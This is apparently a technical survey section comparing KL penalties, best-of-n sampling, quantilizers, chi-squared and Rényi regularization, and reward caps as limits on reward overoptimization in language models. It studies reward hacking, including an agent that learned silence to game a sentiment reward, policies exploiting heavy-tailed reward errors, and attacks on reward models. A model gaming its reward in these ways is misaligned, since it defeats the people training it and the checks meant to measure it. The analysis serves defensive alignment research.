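KL penalties and best-of-$n$ sampling are two common ways to keep a language model near its reference policy. A KL penalty is applied during training. Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no further training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This limits the density ratio of every response, as the quantilizer's guarantee requires. KL-penalized training generally doesn't, because the penalty depends on an average.

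### The policy that a KL penalty favors

KL-penalized training maximizes the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. To find the best policy for a single prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result turns the objective into

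$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. They point out that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect.

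A quantilizer uses scores only to rank responses. Its density ratio is $1/q$ above the cut-off and 0 below it. Under a KL penalty the ratio is $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, so every additional $\beta$ points of score multiply it by about 2.7. Suppose $\beta=1$, the reference policy gives a disastrous response one time in a million, and all other responses score 0. If a flaw in the proxy reward gives the disastrous response a score of 10, the optimal policy under the KL penalty produces it 2.2% of the time. If the flaw gives it a score of 20, the policy produces it 99.8% of the time. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ produces it at most one time in 100,000 in both cases. Bounding the reward limits the ratio under a KL penalty, but the limit grows exponentially with the reward's range. If the reward is unbounded, heavy-tailed error can remove the protection altogether.

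Carey's objection to mixed rewards concerns algorithms that settle on a single action. Splitting the KL penalty into two parts shows why this optimum is different:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]+\beta\,H(\pi),\qquad H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Without it, the objective would be an average of $r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which the policy would maximize by always giving the single best response. The entropy term makes the optimum a distribution over everything the reference policy might produce, so the objection does not apply unless users always take the policy's most likely response.

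Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal still limits the guarantee for this distribution. If a policy's largest density ratio relative to the reference policy is $M$, its guaranteed true value is no better than that of a quantilizer with $q=1/M$. A KL-penalized policy that makes one response 20,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy therefore has a very weak guarantee, even if the two policies are close on average.

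### Best-of-n as a quantilizer with a soft edge

Best-of-n can return a response $y$ only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it. The chance of that is at most $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so

$$\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le n$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the response that best-of-n returns. This is the quantilizer's inequality with $1/q=n$, so the expected cost is at most $n$ times that of the reference policy, whatever the flaws of the reward model.

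Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses tie,

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

When each response is very unlikely, the density ratio is close to $n\,F(y)^{n-1}$. With $n=10$, it is nearly 10 for the best response, 3.9 for one at the 90th percentile and 0.02 for the median one. Best-of-10 returns a response from the best tenth about 65% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ always does. For the same cost bound, the quantilizer's response therefore beats a random reference response by proxy score 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10.

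The density ratio under best-of-n depends only on a response's rank, so a bad response with an extremely high score does no more damage than one that scores just above the rest. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses this dependence on rank to estimate the ratio by drawing extra responses and counting how many score lower.

The KL divergence of best-of-n satisfies

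$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.4 nats for $n=10$. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues refute that with a model that has two equally likely responses. The better one can never become more than twice as likely, so the divergence stays below 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at $n=1{,}000$ and keeps growing. It is accurate when no single response is likely and $n$ is not too large.

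*Soft best-of-n* connects the two techniques. It draws $n$ candidates and picks one at random, with weights proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that its output distribution approaches the KL-penalized optimum as $n$ grows, with the divergence between them shrinking like $1/n$. For any finite $n$, the density ratio is at most $n$, because the chosen response must be among the draws. With 100 candidates, a one-in-a-million disaster has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being chosen, however high its reward, whereas the KL-penalized optimum has no such limit. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that this smoothing also reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy reward is poor.

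The bound loosens as $n$ rises, and at $n=1{,}000$ it permits a thousandfold increase in harm. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n overoptimizes once $n$ passes a critical value. With one imperfect reward model, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems first rose with $n$ and then fell.

### What a limit on KL leaves open

Suppose designers know only that the trained policy is within 2 nats of the reference policy. Let $b$ be the reference policy's probability of a disaster and $a$ the trained policy's. An inequality that *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives on the way to a better-known result shows how large $a$ can be:

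$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \ge\ a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

With $b$ at one in a million, the right-hand side reaches 2 when $a$ is about 0.18. A policy can therefore cause the disaster about 18% of the time and stay within the limit. It otherwise behaves exactly like the reference policy, so it uses the whole allowance to make the disaster more likely.

If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million responses, a quantilizer with a divergence of 2 nats has $1/q=e^2\approx7.4$ and causes it at most 7.4 times in a million. Best-of-19 also has a divergence of at most 2 nats, but it can cause the disaster up to 19 times in a million. To guarantee the quantilizer's figure with a KL limit alone, designers would have to set the limit at about 0.000008 nats, where the policy could hardly learn anything. Even if the reference policy caused the disaster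 only once in a billion responses, a limit of 2 nats would still allow it in about 11% of responses, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio.

Ordinary penalized training can reach this worst case without an adversary choosing the policy. If the proxy reward scores disastrous responses $12.3\beta$ points above all others, and the others all score the same, the optimal policy causes the disaster 18% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap is only about 1.2 points.

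KL limits are more informative about common behavior than about rare behavior. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any kind of response to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which is 0.1 at 0.02 nats. At 2 nats the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds that the limit holds only for the prompts and context in which training measured the divergence. The paper applied its training penalty in one prompting set-up, so the small divergences it recorded don't limit the rate of unsafe answers in plain chat.

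Training usually averages the divergence over prompts as well. An average of 0.1 nats can mean 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves a similar result for supervised fine-tuning, where a model can meet a limit on its average loss of safety while becoming much less safe on a sizable share of safety prompts.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows that the effect of reinforcement learning can differ greatly between prompts. It compares an image generator with a version trained by reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. Averaged over 398 prompts, one image from the trained model was worth about 8 from the original, assuming perfect selection of the best of the 8. But on 20 prompts, the trained model produced a correct image within 128 tries and the original did not. Given 1,024 tries, the original solved half of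 these 20. Training had mostly made rare successes common, as intended. A density-ratio limit of 8 on every prompt would have prevented much of that gain, so keeping the quantilizer's guarantee can mean giving up a lot of performance on hard tasks.

### Chi-squared regularization

Chi-squared divergence charges for the density ratio itself and not for its logarithm:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

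Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose it because they find KL divergence too weak to prevent overoptimization. If this term replaces the KL divergence in the training objective, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\max\left(0,\ 1+\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio now rises in a straight line with the score, and responses with low enough scores drop out completely, as they do under a quantilizer. In the earlier example with $\beta=1$, a disastrous response that scores 10 has a probability of about 11 in a million instead of 2.2%. At a score of 20 it has 21 in a million instead of 99.8%.

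If all rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the ratio is at most $1+R_{\max}/\beta$, compared with $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ under a KL penalty. For $R_{\max}/\beta=10$, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. Chi-squared regularization with a bounded reward therefore meets the quantilizer's condition, and designers can calculate $1/q$ before training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues keep a KL term beside the chi-squared term, which changes their limit only by a constant factor. They also implement the objective as a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of responses.

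The protection comes from the shape of the optimum together with the bounded reward. A limit on chi-squared divergence alone limits only an average. A quantilizer at 2 nats has an average density ratio of 7.4 over its own responses, and another policy with the same average could cause the one-in-a-million disaster 0.25% of the time. That is far below the 18% possible under a KL limit of 2 nats, but still far above the quantilizer's maximum of 7.4 in a million.

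Chi-squared divergence also determines how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the trained policy's responses is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]}=\varepsilon\,\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

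An error of 0.1 and an average ratio of 4 give at most 0.2. Like Gillen's bound, this one also accounts for hidden benefits.

From this, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons their method does nearly as well as any policy that the reference policy's responses cover well. The reference policy covers itself, so the trained policy cannot end up much worse than its starting point, which is close to the bound on harm that designers want. However, the theorem's constants include a factor of $e^{2R_{\max}}$, or about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5, so the number of comparisons required can be enormous. The theorem also assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward apart from random noise. If labelers consistently prefer confident falsehoods, the guarantee applies to a reward that favors those falsehoods.

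*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guarantee from the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. If the correlation is 0.8 and both rewards are measured in standard deviations, each unit of proxy reward predicts 0.8 units of true reward, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.6. If training raises the proxy by 2 units at a chi-squared divergence of 2.5, the true reward rises by at least $0.8\times2-0.6\times\sqrt{2\times2.5}\approx0.26$ units. If the same gain takes a divergence of 4.5, the lower bound falls to $-0.2$, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee can fail if the correlation is overestimated, which can happen because a sample of ten thousand responses will probably contain no one-in-a-million disasters.

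For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there. A penalty on individual actions can be small even when a slight change in steering eventually takes a car off the road.

Researchers disagree about whether chi-squared regularization improves on best-of-n. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* implements it by rejection sampling and proves that expected true reward then doesn't collapse as the number of candidates grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that expected reward is the wrong measure when people only compare responses. They use the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response is truly better than a reference response. By that measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal, and the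 chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse.

Best-of-n still overoptimizes at large $n$ by their measure, so they add a penalty based on how much of a policy's probability lies above $M$ times the reference policy's. That quantity is zero exactly when no response has a density ratio above $M$, which is the quantilizer's condition again. They prove that their version stays optimal and does not get worse as $n$ grows. But a win rate weights a mildly worse answer and a catastrophic one equally, so the cost bound is more relevant for rare disasters.

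### When the reference policy is only a prediction

A language model's reference policy is usually a network trained to predict human text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a capable agent close to such a predictor does not keep the agent close to the people the predictor imitates.

Their first point is that the imitator's training and the penalty limit divergence in the wrong direction. Good imitation makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{humans}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, and the penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small, but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{humans})$ can still be infinite. Suppose humans never take some action and the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from humans because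 it sometimes takes an action they never take.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator whose prior covers every computable account of human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the humans well, there is a slightly longer one that predicts the same behavior until some event $E$ happens and reward-maximizing behavior from then on. If $E$ has never happened, both programs fit the data equally well. The imitator must therefore assign the second program some probability, and only the length of the extra code limits how small that probability is.

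An agent can wait for $E$ and then act as the second program predicts. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the imitator gives that program a probability of about one in a million, so switching to it completely adds about 14 nats to the KL divergence in total, however long the agent goes on maximizing afterwards. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number provably falls extraordinarily slowly. The theorem assumes an imitator that nobody could build, but real data sets have similar gaps, as developers of self-driving cars keep finding with new road conditions.

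They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. A copy of Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. A separate sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. A fixed penalty was hard to tune, so they designed the agent's network with a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on its total divergence from Mixtral in a 256-token conversation.

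With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its KL budget in the first few turns, after which silence was the likely continuation and added almost no KL divergence. It also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it partly learned the same behavior. A language model judge preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

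A total of 20 nats is only 0.08 per token over the conversation, so a per-token figure can make a complete change of behavior look negligible. Cohen and colleagues also doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about $e^{10}$) has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from human behavior than from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that agents exploit simple behaviors that a predictor has failed to rule out. It does not show an agent waiting for a new event, and Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to show their theorem in full.

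Their alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do. Limiting divergence from the imitator therefore also limits divergence from the humans, and an action that no human would take stays impossible. The same reasoning applies to a density-ratio limit.

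A KL limit to the pessimistic imitator would still allow harms that humans cause very rarely, such as a one-in-a-million disaster. A larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest a group of separately trained models as a first step but hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also cite a proof that the imitator's requests for help become rare over time.

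### Resetting the reference policy between stages

Engineers sometimes train in stages and measure each stage's KL penalty from the policy that the last stage produced. Applying the exponential formula $K$ times with the same reward gives

$$\pi_K(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{K\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Five stages at $\beta=1$ therefore reach the same optimum as one stage at $\beta=0.2$. With enough resets, the policy approaches an unrestricted maximizer, even though the penalty looks just as strong in each stage. Suppose again that a disaster has a prior probability of one in a million and that the proxy reward scores it 3 points above everything else.

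| Stage ($\beta=1$) | Probability of disaster | KL from previous stage (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.04% | under 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 14% | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 77% | 1.0 | 10 |

None of the five stages moves the policy by more than about 1 nat, and their sum is 1.3 nats, yet the final policy is 10 nats from where it started. If the reference policy had stayed fixed, further training at $\beta=1$ would have left the disaster's probability at 0.002%. Density ratios compound in the same way when engineers repeatedly train a model to imitate its own best-of-n responses.

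Resets do less damage when the stages use different reward models. The exponent is then the sum of their scores, so unrelated errors partly cancel. The effect of a flaw they all share still grows with every stage. Resetting also lets a policy reach good responses that the original reference policy almost never gave, which may be why engineers do it.

Designers could test each new reference policy before trusting it. In the example, 10,000 sampled responses would probably contain no disasters after the first stage but about four after the second, early enough for designers to stop. The KL divergence from the original reference policy would be a poor substitute for this test, since it is still only 0.002 nats after the second stage.

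## What a ceiling on the reward changes in theory

A KL penalty protects against a wrong score only if the score is not too wrong, because the optimal policy's density ratio grows exponentially with the score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens when errors have no upper limit. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The answer depends mostly on how quickly large errors become rare under the reference policy. An error is heavy-tailed if

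$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

which means that its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. Incomes and stock returns behave this way. Normally distributed errors don't, and count as light-tailed.

### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no KL

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any average proxy reward one cares to name while staying within any KL divergence one cares to name. The policy in the proof copies the reference policy almost everywhere. It only raises the total probability of responses that score above some very high $t$ to $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the average. The KL cost is at most about

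$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to nothing as $t$ rises.

Suppose ordinary responses score about 0, and the reference policy also has a few rare responses, each with probability $1/s^2$, where $s$ is its score. The table shows how far a policy must move from the reference policy to gain 10 points on average by using just one of these rare responses. The last column shows how far it must move if the probability is $e^{-s}$ instead, a light tail.

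| Score of the rare response | Probability needed | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 |

With a light tail, using more extreme responses does not reduce the KL divergence needed for a given gain in the average. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that a limit on KL divergence limits the average of any light-tailed quantity, and that the possible gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

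The same theorem applies to the true reward $V$. If $V$ is light-tailed for both very good and very bad outcomes, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference policy has almost the same true reward, however high its proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although they prove only that the increase in proxy reward brings almost no increase in true reward. Without the assumption about very bad outcomes, the true reward could fall, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a post that presents the same work, warns that it could even go to minus infinity.

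Such a policy would be hard to recognize from its responses, since nearly all of them look like the reference policy's. A reader of the post objected that training has to sample the extreme responses before it can learn them, and that scores this large would stand out as outliers. That seems right for present methods, but the objection would fail for a model that had inferred how its reward is computed and could produce an extreme response it had never tried.

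Penalized training doesn't have to end up there either. Under heavy tails the objective has no maximum, so the result depends on the path training takes. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow as well.

### Light tails help only if the error is independent

If the error $X$ and the true reward $V$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then it can be proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, so overoptimization never occurs.

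Gao and colleagues did observe overoptimization, though, and reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error is not independent of the true reward, and they show that even a mild dependence can cause the problem. In their example, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet the very highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting harder cannot push the true reward above 1.

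Best-of-n can fail in a similar way, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows. If scores are normally distributed, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct answers and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones, best-of-n first helps and later hurts whenever $\mu_c>\mu_w$ but $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly $n^\star$ draws, where

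$$\log n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

If correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, $n^\star$ is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. A modest test could easily miss the second case.

Heavy tails can also undermine satisficing and quantilizing. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that draws from the reference policy but keeps only responses with a proxy reward of at least $t$. They suggest it as a model of a satisficer that takes a random acceptable action. A quantilizer does the same thing when $t$ cuts off the top fraction $q$. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward falls back to that of the reference policy as $t$ rises, because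 a response that passes an extreme threshold most likely does so through a very large error. The bound on the quantilizer's expected harm still holds, but it gets looser as $q$ shrinks, and eventually the extra risk brings no benefit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization of the measure is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm.

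### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. Llama's text is the more relevant test, since nobody uses random tokens as a reference policy.

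Sampling reveals little about extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored only 2.2, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. But the search covered only a tiny part of all possible token sequences, so they cannot rule out that others score far higher.

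Training against a reward model is itself a search for high-scoring responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a small model to attack one of these, with 8 billion parameters, by feeding it token codes directly, which need not form readable text. Under a KL penalty, the attacker's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A second reward model, not used in the training, rated the responses better at first and then worse. Strictly, the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, and this attack did not change that policy. The tail would change if engineers made the trained policy the new reference.

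Rewards from the outside world are a bigger worry. The post on catastrophic Goodhart mentions agents that exploit a bug in a physics simulator to get values thousands of times higher than normal, and models that persuade a judge using an open-ended scale to write down a huge number. An agent trained to maximize its expected wealth might try to hack its bank account, even with a tiny chance of success, if success would let it set the balance to any amount.

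### Capping each response

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* names two ways out: limit every density ratio, as a quantilizer does, or bound the reward. Once every response earns between 0 and $R$, a response with probability 0.001% can add at most $0.00001R$ to the average, so rare extremes stop paying. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the general limit from Pinsker's inequality. For rewards between 0 and $R$ it reads

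$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\ \le\ R\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

With a ceiling of $R=1$, a divergence of 0.00015 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.009. Without a ceiling, the same divergence raised it by 10 points.

Every reward model technically already has a ceiling, because a language model can write only finitely many responses of limited length. But if nobody has chosen that ceiling, it may be far too high to matter. Mroueh points out that the last layer of a typical reward model can output any number.

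A ceiling helps only where the size of a score matters. Best-of-n and quantilizers use only the ranking, so a gradual cap such as the sigmoid does not change their choices, and a hard cap affects them only by creating ties. KL-penalized training also depends on the size of the scores. Zhang and colleagues raised the magnitude of their proxy rewards to the sixth, eighth and tenth power, keeping the sign. This preserves every ranking but stretches the extremes, whereas a cap compresses them. With the same KL penalty, the second reward model's scores now rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

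The alternative to capping the reward is to penalize the density ratio. Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio. At order 2 it is closely related to chi-squared divergence. At infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so limiting it gives the quantilizer's condition. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 bounds the gain in proxy reward for many heavy tails, though not for power laws like the one in the table. In their experiments, the second reward model's scores leveled off instead of collapsing.

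### Capping the average instead

It matters a great deal whether the cap applies to each response or to their average. Kwa and colleagues consider training that maximizes

$$\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The published formula has a plus sign before the KL term, but a penalty has to be subtracted. The first term can never exceed 1. With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can bring that term arbitrarily close to 1 through rare, enormous scores, with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Any policy that diverges more to give better answers therefore does worse on this objective, and every near-optimal policy has a true reward close to the reference policy's.

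Suppose 13.5% of the reference policy's responses are good and score 3, and nearly all the others score 0. A policy that gives only good responses has a divergence of 2 nats, so at $\beta=0.1$ its objective is $\sigma(3)-0.2\approx0.75$. A second policy matches the reference policy, except that one in 100,000 of its responses scores a million. Its average score is above 10, so its objective is almost exactly 1. This is higher than the first policy's objective, even though the second policy's ordinary answers are no better than the reference policy's.

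If the sigmoid applies to each response before averaging, the good policy still gets 0.75. The rival gets only 0.56, the same as the reference policy, because its enormous score now counts as 1 and almost never occurs. As with the agent whose goal was nine paperclips, only a cap applied before averaging removes the value of a very unlikely high score.

Holding the KL divergence at a fixed target, which some engineers do by adjusting $\beta$ during training, can lead to the same problem. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy with three settings: how good its answers are, how often it hacks, and how extreme the hacks are. At a fixed divergence, it can make its hacks more extreme only by hacking less often or by lowering the quality of its answers. Once most of the average reward comes from hacks, lowering quality loses less reward than hacking less often. A ceiling on the reward for each response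 limits how much reward the policy can gain from more extreme hacks.

### A density-ratio bound from a cap and a penalty

A cap on each response also gives KL-penalized training a guarantee of the quantilizer's kind. The density ratio at the optimum is $e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the numerator is at most $e^{R/\beta}$, and $Z$ is at least 1 because it averages numbers that are all at least 1. Therefore

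$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\ \le\ e^{R/\beta}$$

for every prompt and every complete response. Bhatnagar proves this for rewards of 0 or 1. The expected cost is then at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times the reference policy's, whatever the flaws of the reward, just as for a quantilizer with $q=e^{-R/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ (with $R=1$) | Largest density ratio | Limit for a one-in-a-million disaster |
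|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 148 in a million |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | none |

The bound depends only on the ratio of the ceiling $R$ to the penalty $\beta$, so doubling the ceiling loosens the bound as much as halving the penalty does. There is no bound without a penalty.

Designers can often do better than this by measuring the reference policy's average capped reward, $\bar r$. Since the exponential curve bends upward, $Z$ is at least $e^{\bar r/\beta}$ (Jensen's inequality). With a ceiling of $c$, the density ratio is at most

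$$e^{(c-\bar r)/\beta}$$

and the reward needs no lower limit. What counts is the headroom between the reference policy's present average and the ceiling. In the sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues, if the comparison response is a fresh draw from the reference policy, $\bar r$ is exactly 0.5 by symmetry. The limit at $\beta=0.1$ is then 148 and not 22,000. For a hard ceiling of 5, which they also tried, a reference average of 0 and the same $\beta$ would give $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. That cap rules out infinite rewards but guarantees nothing useful.

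The bound holds for the exactly optimal policy, which training only approaches. If a policy's objective value is $\delta$ below the maximum, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is exactly $\delta/\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$, a shortfall of 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.02 nats. Even if the optimal policy causes a disaster only 7.4 times in a million, a policy at that divergence could cause one about 0.4% of the time. The cap leaves little incentive to move to such a policy, but does not rule it out.

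With a pass/fail reward, the optimum raises the log-odds of success by the same $1/\beta$ on every prompt. Real training can depart from this formula, as it did with Bhatnagar's image generator. Under the best single shift in log-odds, 61.5% of the trained model's images would have been correct, but 68.0% were, and the gains differed between prompts by much more than chance would explain. Unlike the setting the formula describes, the run applied its penalty at each step of drawing an image, used a graded reward, and stopped before the optimum.

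Resetting the reference policy multiplies the exponent by the number of stages. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, one stage allows a ratio of 7.4, and five stages allow $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Still, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that resets improved a model trained to summarize posts. They argue that resets steer training toward flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward, and that reward models tend to be more accurate there. This may well be true on average, but it does not limit the worst case. They note that a policy could still settle in a flat region where the reward is wrong.

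### A hack that fits under the ceiling

Suppose the reference policy hacks in 0.1% of its responses, and every honest response earns 0.3. At the KL-penalized optimum, the odds of a hack are its odds under the reference policy times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is how much more the hack earns. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the same formula for any two outputs.

With $\beta=0.5$ and a hack that earns 5, the gap of 4.7 multiplies the odds of hacking by about 12,000, and the policy hacks 92% of the time. A ceiling of 1 shrinks the gap to 0.7, so the odds rise about fourfold and the policy hacks 0.4% of the time, which is almost exactly what the headroom bound allows.

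Now suppose the hack earns 0.95, just under the ceiling, and set $\beta=0.1$. The cap doesn't change this hack's reward. The gap of 0.65 between the hack and honest work multiplies the hack's odds by 665, and the policy hacks 40% of the time. This happens without any extreme score, because the hack earns nearly full marks every time and honest work does not.

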